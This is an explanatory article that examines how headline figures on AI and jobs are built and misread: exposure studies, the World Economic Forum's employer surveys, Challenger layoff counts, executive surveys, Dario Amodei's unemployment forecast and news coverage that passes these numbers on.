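| Goldman Sachs, 300 million | Work, converted into full-time jobs | Work worldwide | Generative AI of early 2023 |
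| Chopra and colleagues, 11.7% | Wages paid for exposed skills | US wages | AI tools available in 2025 |
| Anthropic, 33% | Tasks, weighted by time spent | Tasks in US computer and mathematical jobs | Claude as people used it by early 2026, on tasks rated feasible in 2023 |

Subtracting one row from another is meaningless because the figures measure different things. The International Monetary Fund's 60% and the Iceberg Index's 11.7% could both be right about the same country in the same year.

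### Reading exposure as job loss

None of these studies estimates how many people will lose their jobs. Eloundou and colleagues say their measure does not separate AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them.

TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a critique by a US advocacy group, lists three questionable assumptions behind exposure scores: that non-experts or AI tools can judge whether AI could do a real task, that a job is just a collection of separate tasks, and that employers will replace a worker whose tasks AI can do. The first two are weaknesses in the scores. The annotators in the 2023 study mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to, and barbers received fairly high exposure scores. Eloundou and colleagues concede that much of their analysis would fail if jobs don't divide neatly into tasks. But the studies described here don't make the third assumption. People add it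 when they turn "exposed" into "at risk of losing their jobs".

Arntz and colleagues explain why a job that machines could do may survive. Firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labor elsewhere. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations and 148 million US jobs, adds that AI can lower the price of a service so much that customers buy more of it and employment grows. It also notes that some customers want to deal with a person and some institutions need a person to hold accountable. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring people about jobs, but economists make the same arguments.

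These figures have a precedent in the offshoring research that Frey and Osborne built on. In it, the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22–29% of US jobs could be moved abroad, or would become possible to move within a decade or two. Anthropic points out that most of the vulnerable jobs were still growing healthily ten years later. The analogy with AI is limited, because AI is improving much faster than foreign workers' ability to do American office jobs was.

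### Ratings that newer models have overtaken

The opposite error is to treat an old rating as an upper limit. Cohere's *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026) cites an index that scores current AI about 26 percentage points higher than the early-2023 model behind the 80% figure. Cohere sells AI to businesses, so it has some reason to emphasize progress, but AI has almost certainly improved since then. The 2023 raters did allow for software that nobody had built yet, so the 49% figure is less likely to be out of date than the 19% or the 3%.

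The reassuring 9% may now be the most outdated of these estimates. It is so much lower than 47% partly because many workers in high-risk occupations deal with people, which seemed hard to automate in 2013. In Anthropic's data, customer service representatives are now the second most exposed occupation. This doesn't overturn the whole argument, since a telephone inquiry is easier to automate than a face-to-face meeting, but dealing with customers no longer protects a job as it seemed to in 2013.

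New figures can also depend on old ratings. Observed exposure counts only tasks that raters considered feasible in 2023, so a task they ruled out cannot raise an occupation's score, however often people use Claude for it. Anthropic acknowledges that the underlying ratings could be updated. The Monetary Fund's method has a different problem because it compares scores with their median. If AI became twice as good at everything, the median would rise along with the scores, and the Fund would still report 60%.

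Even an updated figure can hide progress if it depends on a threshold. Suppose AI improves and can now do nine of the town's ten bookkeeping tasks and four of the ten nursing tasks. The share of all tasks exposed rises from 24% to 42%, but the share of jobs with at least half of their tasks exposed stays at 20%, because nursing is still just below that threshold. Once AI can do one more nursing task, the share of jobs rises to 80%. A newspaper that followed only this number would report no change and then an alarming jump, even though AI had improved fairly steadily.

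Some researchers have redone the ratings. For *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, a later OECD paper, researchers asked AI experts about roughly 100 skills and abilities. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics released its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*.

### How well exposure predicts

The best defense of exposure measures is that they have predicted well where people would use AI. Anthropic found that 97% of Claude use fell on tasks that the 2023 raters had considered feasible for AI, with or without extra software, though about half of all tasks were in this category. The stronger evidence is that the tasks raters thought a chatbot could speed up by itself made up about 15% of tasks in the 2023 study but account for 68% of Claude use.

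People rarely use AI for tasks that raters thought it couldn't help with, but many tasks they thought it could help with show no observed use at all. The raters judged, for example, that a language model could speed up authorizing drug refills. Anthropic agrees but has never observed Claude doing it. Laws, missing software and the need for a person to check the work can all prevent people from using AI for a task it could help with.

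Exposure is a poorer guide to employment, though not a useless one. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) revisited its 14% estimate, which was based on 2012 survey data, and examined what had happened by 2019. Employment had grown by an average of 12% across the occupations and countries it covered. It grew by 18% in the half of occupations with the lowest automation risk and by 6% in the half with the highest. The ratings correctly identified which half would grow more slowly, but reading them as a forecast of job losses would have been badly wrong. They also missed some individual cases, such as food preparation assistants, who had the highest risk of any occupation, at 50%, and the second-fastest growth.

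The evidence for generative AI is thinner. Anthropic compared observed exposure with the official US employment projections for 2024 to 2034 and found that each extra 10 percentage points of exposure was associated with 0.6 points less projected growth. The 2023 ratings alone showed no such relationship. Because the growth figures are projections, the match shows only that two sets of analysts agree. Anthropic found no systematic rise in actual unemployment among the most exposed workers, though its method could detect only a gap of about one percentage point or more.

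Cohere describes a study that used a more current index, in which 10 extra points of exposure were associated with a 5.6 to 8.5 point fall in an occupation's employment. If that result holds up, it would be much stronger evidence that exposure matters for jobs, and that the older scores did not show this because they were out of date.

Economists mostly use exposure scores to rank occupations, which is sounder than using them to produce headline percentages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used such a ranking to find the gap among young workers, for which it doesn't matter whether the national total is 19% or 49%. But the ranking has to be right, and Cohere reports that scores from different research groups correlate weakly and sometimes negatively. Studies with conflicting results on whether exposed workers are doing worse may be counting different workers as exposed.

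## How do employer surveys and layoff counts become headline totals?

Some of the most quoted figures about AI and jobs are based on what employers say about themselves. The World Economic Forum asks large companies which roles they expect to grow or shrink, and has used their answers to forecast 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced ones by 2030. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that companies hire to help laid-off staff find work, counts announced layoffs and records the reasons employers give. In the first eleven months of 2026, it counted 142,393 layoffs that employers attributed to AI. These totals are much more precise than the employer statements they are based on.

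### From 1,043 answers to 170 million jobs

Between May and September 2024, the World Economic Forum surveyed executives at 1,043 companies with a total of 14.1 million employees, across 22 industries and 55 economies. *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) used their answers to forecast that by 2030 employers would create 170 million jobs, equal to 14% of today's total, and displace 92 million, or 8%, for a net gain of 78 million.

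The World Economic Forum describes its calculation in a method appendix. Each employer named up to five main roles it expected to grow, up to five it expected to shrink and up to five it expected to stay the same. It could also name small but strategically important roles it expected to grow. The employer then estimated what share of its staff each group made up and how much the growing and shrinking groups would change by 2030. For each role, the Forum averaged the answers of the employers that named it, counting "stable" as zero change.

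Suppose 100 employers name warehouse managers in a survey, and warehouse managers make up the same share of staff at each. Fifty employers expect to have 20% more of them by 2030, 30 expect no change, and 20 expect 10% fewer.

Growth: 0.5 × 20% = 10%. Decline: 0.2 × 10% = 2%. Net growth: 10% − 2% = 8%.

The Forum then multiplies the result by the number of people worldwide who do that job. If there are 10 million warehouse managers, that would mean 1 million jobs created and 200,000 displaced, for a net gain of 800,000. The Forum adds up these figures for all the roles for which enough employers answered to get the headline totals.

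The worldwide numbers come from the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work. Its data sort employees into broad groups of occupations, so the Forum had to approximate how many people hold each specific job. The data also lacked a breakdown for China, so the Forum assumed that Chinese workers are spread across occupations in the same way as workers elsewhere. Including them raised the number of employees from 2.18 billion to 2.76 billion, which means the occupations of about a fifth of the total are assumed.

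The forecast covers only 1.18 billion of the 2.76 billion employees, or 43%, because too few employers answered about the roles held by the other 1.58 billion. The 92 million jobs that employers are forecast to displace, described as "8% of total employment", are 8% of the jobs covered. They are about 3% of all 2.76 billion, but that would be the true rate only if nobody in the missing roles lost a job.

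### How much of the total is AI

The Forum asked employers which trends were behind the changes they expected, and AI was one of many. The table shows the net effect of each trend for which the Forum's chapter on jobs gives a figure.

| Driver | Net change in jobs by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Wider digital access | +10 million |
| Growing working-age populations | +9 million |
| Adapting to climate change | +5 million |
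| Subsidies, conflicts and trade restrictions | +5 million |
| Aging and shrinking working-age populations | +4 million |
| Cutting carbon emissions | +3 million |
| AI and information processing | +2 million |
| Energy technology | +1 million |
| Rising cost of living | +1 million |
| Slower economic growth | −1 million |
| Robots and autonomous systems | −5 million |

These add up to 34 million, less than half of the net total. The Forum attributes the growth of some large occupations, such as delivery drivers and building workers, to many trends at once.

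Employers expected AI to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million. AI therefore accounts for about a tenth of the 92 million displaced jobs and less than 3% of the net gain of 78 million. Farmworkers account for 35 million of that gain, and the Forum attributes the growth in farm jobs mainly to the green transition. Reading the 92 million as a forecast of jobs lost to AI overstates the employers' estimate about tenfold.

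The 9 million could well be too low. Employers answered in mid-2024, when AI agents could do far less than they can now, and they listed robots and digital access separately from AI, although a company may close its ticket offices because of all three. Expectations can also change quickly. In the Forum's 2023 edition, graphic designers were a moderately growing occupation. Two years later they were just outside the ten fastest-declining ones, which the Forum suggests may reflect generative AI's growing ability to do knowledge work.

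### Five editions, three gains and two losses

The 2025 report was the fifth in the series. The net total has changed sign three times.

| Edition | Forecast for | Created | Displaced | Net | Jobs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2020 | 2.0 million | 7.1 million | −5.1 million | 15 economies |
| 2018 | 2022 | 133 million | 75 million | +58 million | Large firms outside farming in 20 economies |
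| 2020 | 2025 | 97 million | 85 million | +12 million | 26 economies |
| 2023 | 2027 | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million | 673 million jobs |
| 2025 | 2030 | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million | 1.18 billion jobs |

Employers' moods may have swung this much, but the scope and method of the forecast changed as well. For the 2018 edition, the Forum surveyed 313 companies with more than 15 million employees, according to the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018). Those companies expected to cut 984,000 jobs and add 1.74 million. The press release, the World Economic Forum's *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), describes the totals as an extrapolation to everyone who worked for large firms outside agriculture in the 20 economies. Dividing the published totals by the survey's own shows that each job the companies mentioned became about 76 jobs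 in the headline:

75 million ÷ 984,000 ≈ 76, and 133 million ÷ 1.74 million ≈ 76.

The 2018 forecast left out farming, but farmworkers account for nearly half of the net gain in the 2025 forecast. Without them, the 2025 net gain would be 43 million jobs, below the 58 million forecast in 2018.

Comparing the headline totals in the last two editions is misleading because the Forum nearly doubled the number of jobs it covered. Expected displacement rose from 83 million jobs in 2023 to 92 million in 2025, but fell from 12% to 8% as a share of the jobs covered.

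### Checking an old forecast

Nobody can properly check the job totals. The 2018 forecast was about jobs that large firms would add or cut as machines took over tasks, and no statistical agency counts those separately from jobs gained or lost for other reasons. The pandemic also disrupted employment in 2020. The Forum's 2016 forecast of a net loss of 5.1 million jobs by 2020 estimated the effect of disruptive changes in the labor market, not the change in total employment. US employment grew by more than 10 million between the start of 2015 and the eve of the pandemic, but that doesn't disprove the forecast, because growth elsewhere in the economy can outweigh a loss of 5 million.

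The Forum's forecasts about tasks are easier to check. In 2018, employers said that machines did 29% of the hours spent on tasks at their companies. They expected this to reach 42% by 2022, and the Forum forecast that machines would be doing more than half of all tasks by 2025. The 2023 edition put the share at 34%, a rise of about five points when employers had expected thirteen.

For the 2025 edition, the Forum added a category for tasks that people and technology do together, which makes comparison harder. Employers said that technology mainly did 22% of tasks, people alone did 47%, and the two shared 30%. Technology's share is 37% if half of the shared tasks count as its work, and it reaches the 2018 forecast only if all of them do.

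Employers overestimated how fast they would automate, so a reader who believed them in 2018 would have worried too much, or at least too early. That is a reason to discount their forecasts of automation, but the next error could go the other way, because AI now improves faster than the technology employers had in mind before 2022.

### What the totals leave out

The Forum sought out companies with at least 500 employees and states that its survey doesn't cover small firms or informal work. This matters most for the largest number in the forecast, a gain of 35 million farmworkers, which would be an increase of about 17% on a total of more than 200 million. The growth rate comes from large employers, who are a poor guide to what will happen on small farms.

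Employer surveys leave out companies that don't exist yet. Many of the jobs that AI makes possible may appear at new firms, so this omission probably makes the forecast too pessimistic about job creation. Existing employers also can't see their effects on each other. If every bank plans to hire because it expects to win customers from its rivals, the banks' plans add up to more jobs than banking will have.

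The Forum's averages depend on how many employers gave each answer. As the appendix describes it, a company with 600 staff seems to count as much as one with 600,000. The answers are also plans for five or six years ahead, which companies often revise.

The Forum publishes no range around its projected net gain of 78 million jobs, but a rough calculation suggests that the range might have to be wide. One percentage point of 1.18 billion jobs is 11.8 million, so if employers overestimated growth by one point on average, the total would be off by more than the number of jobs they expect AI to displace. If they overestimated growth by three and a half points and underestimated decline by as much, the net gain would be roughly zero. Errors of that size over five years would not be unusual.

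### What the Forum says the figures are for

In its preface, the World Economic Forum presents the series as a way to understand how occupations are changing and to find ways for workers to move into the jobs of the future. In the appendix, it recommends the survey to companies and governments for workforce planning. For these purposes, the lists of growing and shrinking roles are more useful than the totals. A college that trains administrative assistants can use the forecast that employers will need fewer of them, and it doesn't matter to the college whether the world gains 78 million jobs or loses 14 million.

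The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) also acknowledges its limits in places. Its chapter on jobs warns that conclusions from the 1.18 billion workers "should not be treated as comprehensive". Its conclusions describe a "strongly net-positive" outlook but add that "uncertainty remains high". The press release includes neither warning. Its headline promises "78 Million New Job Opportunities by 2030", which is a strange description of a net figure, since the Forum forecasts 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost.

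The same press release contains another much-repeated figure, that 41% of employers plan to reduce their workforce as AI automates certain tasks. This is a share of companies, so one that plans to leave ten posts empty counts the same as one that plans to dismiss ten thousand people, and the figure doesn't show how many jobs are at stake. Employers could also choose more than one plan. In the same survey, 77% intended to train their staff, and almost half expected to move people from jobs exposed to AI into other parts of the business.

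### Counting layoffs that employers blame on AI

Layoff announcements seem to be firmer evidence than plans for 2030. According to the human resources trade publication HR Dive, Challenger, Gray & Christmas collects the announcements from public statements and government filings and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. The firm has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026 and 692,510 in the year to that point, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). The AI figures below for November 2026 and the year to date come from 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news story about the same Challenger data. The October figure is calculated from the story's report that November's AI cuts were more than 16 times October's. The May figures are from eWeek's *AI Is Now the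 Leading Reason Employers Cite for Layoffs* (2026). The 2025 figure is the full-year total of 54,836 in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), minus December's 142 cuts. The shares for October and for 2025 in the table are calculated from Challenger's totals.

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 5% |
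| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | About 1,300 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's share of planned job cuts for the year has more than quadrupled, while the number of cuts attributed to AI has risen 2.6-fold. The share grew faster because total cuts fell. In 2025 the leading reason for layoffs was the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting program, with 293,753 planned cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Most of those cuts did not recur in 2026, so other reasons, including AI, now make up a larger share.

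The monthly figures swing because a few large companies dominate them. In November, Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Ohio employers announced 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those were Procter & Gamble's and Challenger recorded them under AI, one company's plan for the next four years would account for most of November's AI total.

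CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, warns readers to treat the layoff count with caution because it does not separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones. News reports can easily present planned cuts as jobs already lost. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a story reposted from The Hill, reported that US employers "shed 75,321 jobs" in November, but employers had only announced plans to cut those jobs.

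These announcements are also a small part of all layoffs. US employers laid off or discharged 21.2 million people in 2025, which works out to about 19 million over eleven months. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI are 0.7% of that eleven-month figure. A reader who takes "AI is behind 21% of job cuts" to mean a fifth of all layoffs overestimates the share about thirtyfold.

### Do employers blame AI too much or too little?

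Challenger records the reasons employers give for layoffs, and cannot check whether AI caused a particular cut. Many economists think that companies exaggerate AI's role, which is now called "AI washing". In January 2026 the research firm Oxford Economics argued that some companies were presenting layoffs as good news when the real cause was a problem such as overhiring, Fortune (2026) reported. Telling investors that AI has made staff unnecessary sounds better than telling them that sales are weak. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* quotes a similar argument from the market research firm Forrester, that many companies announcing AI layoffs don't have tested AI ready to do the work.

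Built In also describes a survey in which 60% of more than 1,000 executives said they had reduced headcount because of what they expected AI to do. Whether these cuts count as AI layoffs depends partly on the definition. The workers lost their jobs because of their employers' expectations of AI, even if no AI has taken over their work. If the employers are wrong, they may have to hire again.

Some technology companies are cutting staff to pay for AI infrastructure. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in a statement quoted by CBS News that whether or not AI was replacing the individual jobs, "the money for those roles is". A programmer whose salary now goes toward a data center has been displaced by AI spending, but estimates of which tasks AI can do would not show that job as at risk.

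Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing" along with some real displacement, and that he didn't know the exact percentage. Nobody else seems to know either. The critics have shown that companies have a motive to exaggerate, and that the national data contain no wave of AI layoffs. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-market analytics firm Lightcast, who saw no sign in the data that AI was replacing workers en masse. But 142,393 cuts are too few to show up clearly in national data even if AI caused all of them, so the lack of a visible wave can't establish how many it caused.

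There is some evidence that layoff counts can also understate AI's role. In the first half of 2025, employers attributed 75 job cuts to AI and 20,000 to technological change more broadly. HR Dive reported that Andy Challenger suspected some of the 20,000 were AI layoffs that companies had called a "technological update" to avoid press coverage. By the end of that year, the AI total was 54,836. AI improved in those six months, but not enough to explain a rise from 75 to more than 54,000. Much of the jump must come from a change in what companies were willing to say, or from a few very large announcements.

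In 2025 a company could expect bad publicity for naming AI as a reason for layoffs, and by 2026 it might expect a higher share price, so the trend in the count is as doubtful as its level. Many announcements are also vague. Salesforce, Lufthansa, Accenture and Standard Chartered have all cited AI "at least in part" for job cuts, according to The Irish Times (2026), and a count of cuts can't show how large that part was.

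The count misses slower hiring, the best-documented harm from AI so far, because an employer who stops hiring junior staff has nothing to announce. Challenger's total since 2023 is 214,218, while the poll of workers described earlier implies almost 5 million job losses over about the same period. The poll's figure is probably too high, but announcements by large companies could easily miss most job losses at small ones.

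### Asking a broader range of executives

Surveys that draw a representative sample of companies avoid some of these problems. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The central bank or one of its regional branches runs the survey in three of the countries, and many of the executives answer it regularly. The American and British panels don't pay participants and recruit them by telephone to confirm who they are, which matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

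About 69% of the companies used AI, but more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment at their company over the past three years, and the average effect was close to zero. For the next three years, 63% expected no effect, 18% expected a small reduction in staff and 8% expected a reduction of more than 5%. Most of the others expected an increase. On average, executives expected employment to fall by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028. US employers lay off or discharge about that many people in a month.

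Yotzov and colleagues calculated the average by giving each answer a value: 2.5% for a small effect, 7.5% for a large one. The reductions contribute

0.18 × 2.5% + 0.08 × 7.5% ≈ 1.05%,

and the expected increases offset about a third of that. But a company that plans to halve its workforce counts as cutting 7.5%. If the companies in the "large" group expected to cut 20% on average, the overall fall would be 1.7%, more than twice as big. The survey is good evidence that most companies expect little change, and weaker evidence about how much the exceptions will cut.

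The researchers found that the executives' past forecasts of sales and employment a year ahead closely matched what happened. Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of AI's effects three years ahead. Like the Forum's survey, this one leaves out companies that don't exist yet, and Yotzov and colleagues point out that it also ignores the jobs that higher productivity might create elsewhere by raising incomes or lowering prices.

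American and British executives were less optimistic about AI's effect on jobs than the employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum. The Forum's employers expected AI to add a net 2 million jobs to 1.18 billion by 2030, an increase of about 0.2%. The American executives expected a fall of 1.2% over three years, and the British executives expected a fall of 1.4%. Differences in country and company size probably explain part of the gap, and the timing of the surveys may explain more. In early 2025, executives in the same British survey expected a fall of only 0.8%.

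A smaller group of British companies that expected AI to reduce their staff said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. If they are right, most of the jobs that AI removes will never appear in a layoff count. Workers in a US survey with the same questions were more optimistic, expecting AI to raise employment at their companies by 0.5%.

### Dario Amodei's forecast

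The best-known forecast by an AI executive came in May 2025, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He thought that AI companies and governments were playing down the danger and that people deserved a warning. He based the forecast on how fast AI was improving and on his expectation that companies would go from using it to help their staff to using it to replace them. He didn't use a survey, present an economic model or give a probability.

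The word "could" makes the forecast hard to judge. Amodei was not giving his overall best guess, and he didn't describe a precise scenario in which unemployment would reach 20%. That November he added a rough condition on *60 Minutes*, saying a significant effect on jobs was hard to avoid without intervention. If governments intervene and unemployment stays low, he can reasonably say the warning worked.

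The two halves of the forecast also don't fit together well. The United States has about 170 million people in its labor force, so unemployment of 10–20% would mean 17 to 34 million people out of work, compared with about 7 million now. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up about 7.4% of employment, or 12 million people. If half of them lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would rise to about 7.5%. Some entry-level office workers are older than 25, but many people under 25 work in shops, restaurants and hospitals. For unemployment to reach even 10%, AI would have to displace many experienced workers too. Readers who remember only the part about entry-level jobs will miss that.

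Other technology executives objected within weeks. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and argued that companies hire more people when they become more productive. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said his company worked with businesses of every kind and had seen no evidence that they were replacing entry-level workers wholesale. Altman's remark about "some real displacement" eight months later was a small step toward Amodei's view.

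All of these people sell AI or the chips that run it. A forecast that AI will soon do the work of junior lawyers and analysts advertises the product, and a forecast that it will create jobs reassures customers and governments about it. Their interests are a reason to look for other evidence, but they don't show who is right.

Amodei defended the forecast more fully in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that AI differs from earlier technologies in its speed and breadth. Farmworkers who lost their jobs to machines could move to factories, and later to offices. If AI improves at most kinds of office work at once, a displaced analyst may find that AI can also do the jobs she would have moved to. This is the strongest part of his case, and it doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The usual reply is that companies take years to reorganize and that some work will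 still need a person.

Eighteen months after the interview, the evidence supports Amodei's view of the technology better than his view of jobs. AI has improved very quickly, but US unemployment was 4% in November 2026 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The early end of his range has passed without a rise. The late end is May 2030, and economists at Goldman Sachs expect AI to displace more workers after 2027 (Cameron, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, 2026). To reach even 10% by then, unemployment would have to rise by about 1.7 percentage points a year, starting now. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected about 6% even if AI progressed rapidly.

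## Which figures do the news media pass on?

Most people never open a World Economic Forum report or an economics working paper. They see a number that a journalist picked from one, often in a headline. In *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?* (2026), TechEquity, the US advocacy group that criticized exposure scores, tried to trace the research behind those headlines. It read 28 studies that it describes as among the most widely cited in news articles and opinion pieces. By its count, 13 found that AI was causing or would cause significant job displacement, 13 found it unclear whether, when or how AI would displace jobs, and 2 projected that new jobs would offset any losses.

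TechEquity adds that the 13 uncertain studies tended to use more careful methods, and that readers are less likely to have seen them in a headline. Its count can't show the second claim, because all 28 studies made the list by being cited in the press, so the uncertain ones must have had a fair amount of coverage too. To show that journalists favor alarming research, TechEquity would need to compare how often they cited each study, or find out what the studies they ignored had concluded. A list in which 13 of 28 studies predict displacement would suggest that the press favors alarming studies if only a fifth of all studies predict it, but the opposite if two-thirds do.

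TechEquity may also have sorted some studies wrongly. More than half of the 13 studies in its displacement group used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do, and such studies usually measure exposure rather than job losses. If TechEquity put some of them in that group because of their exposure scores, it confused exposure with displacement, which it warns readers not to do.

Cautious findings sometimes reach headlines. Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (2026) covered a report by the Budget Lab, a research center at Yale. But the same web page also listed a trending story in which Microsoft's AI chief predicted that AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months. Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA, 2026) later used his forecast as an example of executives' claims that circulate widely on unclear evidence.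 However, SIPA described the forecast as being that AI could displace all white-collar jobs, which is a different claim because a firm can automate work and keep the worker.

### How alarming is coverage of AI?

In SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, Stanford economists describe a "steady drumbeat" of articles forecasting a grim future for white-collar work. That is their impression, and researchers who have analyzed coverage of AI in general report that it is more mixed.

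*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) analyzed 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Roughly 8,900 were about AI. The other 4,000 came up in the same search but were mainly about something else, and served as a comparison. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified the moral of each story and rated its tone as negative, neutral or positive. Human readers checked the models' keywords for 100 articles and found most of the keywords relevant.

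North American articles about AI were about 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than articles from the other regions. But North American news was more negative in general. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of those on other subjects. In the other regions, 13–15% of AI articles were negative.

When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the 15-point gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5 points. This adjustment is less informative than the comparison with other articles, because the same models judged both tone and moral, and a story with a cautionary moral usually has a negative tone.

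Studies that used other methods also found little sign of constant alarm. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) is a hand-coded analysis of 498 Danish articles about AI in companies. Coders rated 47% of them positive and 32% neutral, so at most about a fifth were negative. The institute wants journalists to give more space to companies that don't use AI and to what AI can't do. According to *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three leading US dailies, coverage tends to be cautious and to focus on everyday uses, but is more positive when the only people discussing a tool are its developers or vendors.

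Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2024) studied articles on AI and automation in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from 1985 to 2020. Work was among the most prominent topics, and the coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic over time.

Rating news articles as positive or negative can miss other messages. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on one American, one Dutch and one Brazilian newspaper between June 2020 and September 2023. The researchers found a recurring idea that AI's advance was inevitable, even if nobody knew where it would lead. Optimistic and pessimistic articles could both express this idea, and readers of either might conclude that governments can do little about job losses.

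The Stanford economists could still be right about coverage of jobs. If a newspaper prints ten positive stories about new AI products and two negative ones about employment, all of its jobs coverage is negative even though only 17% of its AI coverage is. Most of these samples also end before 2025, when Amodei made his forecast and employers began attributing large numbers of layoffs to AI.

Journalists can also report a trend before good evidence for it appears. A researcher on the payroll study of young workers, writing for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), recalled that many news articles had claimed AI was disrupting entry-level work when the evidence was "at best weak". The team's data then showed young workers in occupations exposed to AI falling behind, although the cause is still in dispute.

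### One survey, opposite headlines

In January 2025 the World Economic Forum forecast that employers would create 170 million jobs and displace 92 million by 2030. CNN led instead with the share of employers planning cuts. Its story, Dmitracova's *41% of companies worldwide plan to reduce workforces by 2030*, opened by telling readers that AI was coming for their jobs. The Ukrainian news site 112.ua then rewrote the CNN story under the headline *Half of companies worldwide want to replace some workers with artificial intelligence*. The table traces the figure from the Forum to that headline.

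| Version | Claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, report summary | 40% of employers surveyed expect to cut staff where AI can automate tasks | |
| World Economic Forum, press release | 41% plan to cut staff as AI automates certain tasks | "Where" became "as", so a condition now sounds like a certainty |
| Dmitracova, headline | 41% of companies worldwide plan cuts by 2030 due to AI | Large employers in a survey became companies worldwide, and "certain tasks" disappeared |
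| 112.ua, headline | Half of companies worldwide want to replace some workers with AI | 41% became half, and planning cuts became wanting to replace people |

Most of the world's companies are far smaller than the ones the Forum sought out, so its survey can't show what "companies worldwide" plan.

Dmitracova's article included some of what its headline left out. She mentioned that the companies were large, that 77% planned to train their staff and that nearly 70% planned to hire people who could design AI tools. She didn't mention the net gain of 78 million jobs, or the totals for jobs created and lost. She wrote that the report, unlike the 2023 edition, had not described most technologies, including AI, as a net positive for jobs. That may be true of the wording, but in the Forum's chapter on jobs, employers expected net gains from three of the four technology trends, including 2 million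 jobs from AI.

TechRadar's *AI might end up creating more jobs than it ends* drew the opposite conclusion from the same report. Its subheading credited AI with 78 million new jobs, 39 times the net gain employers expected from AI. eWeek's *170 Million New Jobs, 92 Million Lost* called AI a "violent disruptor" and linked it to all 92 million displaced jobs, about ten times the number employers attributed to it.

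CNN's headline was more frightening than TechRadar's, but closer to what the survey found about AI. The 41% at least came from employers' answers to a question about AI, while most of the 78 million had nothing to do with AI.

The World Economic Forum's press release made this confusion easy. It listed economic, demographic and environmental trends as causes of the changes but gave no separate job totals for AI, so a journalist had to open the full chapter to learn that AI accounted for only a small part of the overall totals. GZERO Media's short article *Automation is coming. Are you ready?* avoided the mistake. It gave the 41%, the 77% and both job totals, and attributed the new jobs to several large trends, including AI.

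### The December 2026 edition

The World Economic Forum published its next forecast, *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), on December 3, 2026. In it, more than 1,500 employers expect to create 217 million jobs and displace 128 million by 2032, a net gain of 89 million. This time the Forum included AI's net contribution, a gain of 0.4 million jobs, in its key findings.

Journalists again led with different numbers. Euronews' *WEF projects 89 million more jobs by 2032 despite AI disruption* (2026) and Kitson's *Global labour market to grow by 89m jobs by 2032* (2026) led with job growth. Tilo's *1 in 7 workers at risk despite 89m net jobs gain* (2026) and Gibson's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026) led with the danger to workers.

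Employers expect AI to make almost no difference to the total number of jobs, as Euronews explained in its summary. But both growth headlines used the word "despite" about AI, so a reader would naturally assume that it reduces the total. The net figure also leaves out a large change, which is more informative to someone worried about AI than anything in the four headlines. According to CFi.CN's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026), a Chinese news brief, employers now expect AI to create about 19 million jobs and displace about 18 million, twice the 9 million in the previous edition. The new forecast covers more jobs, roughly 1.5 billion if 89 million is 6% of them, but the share that AI displaces has still risen from about 0.8% to 1.2%.

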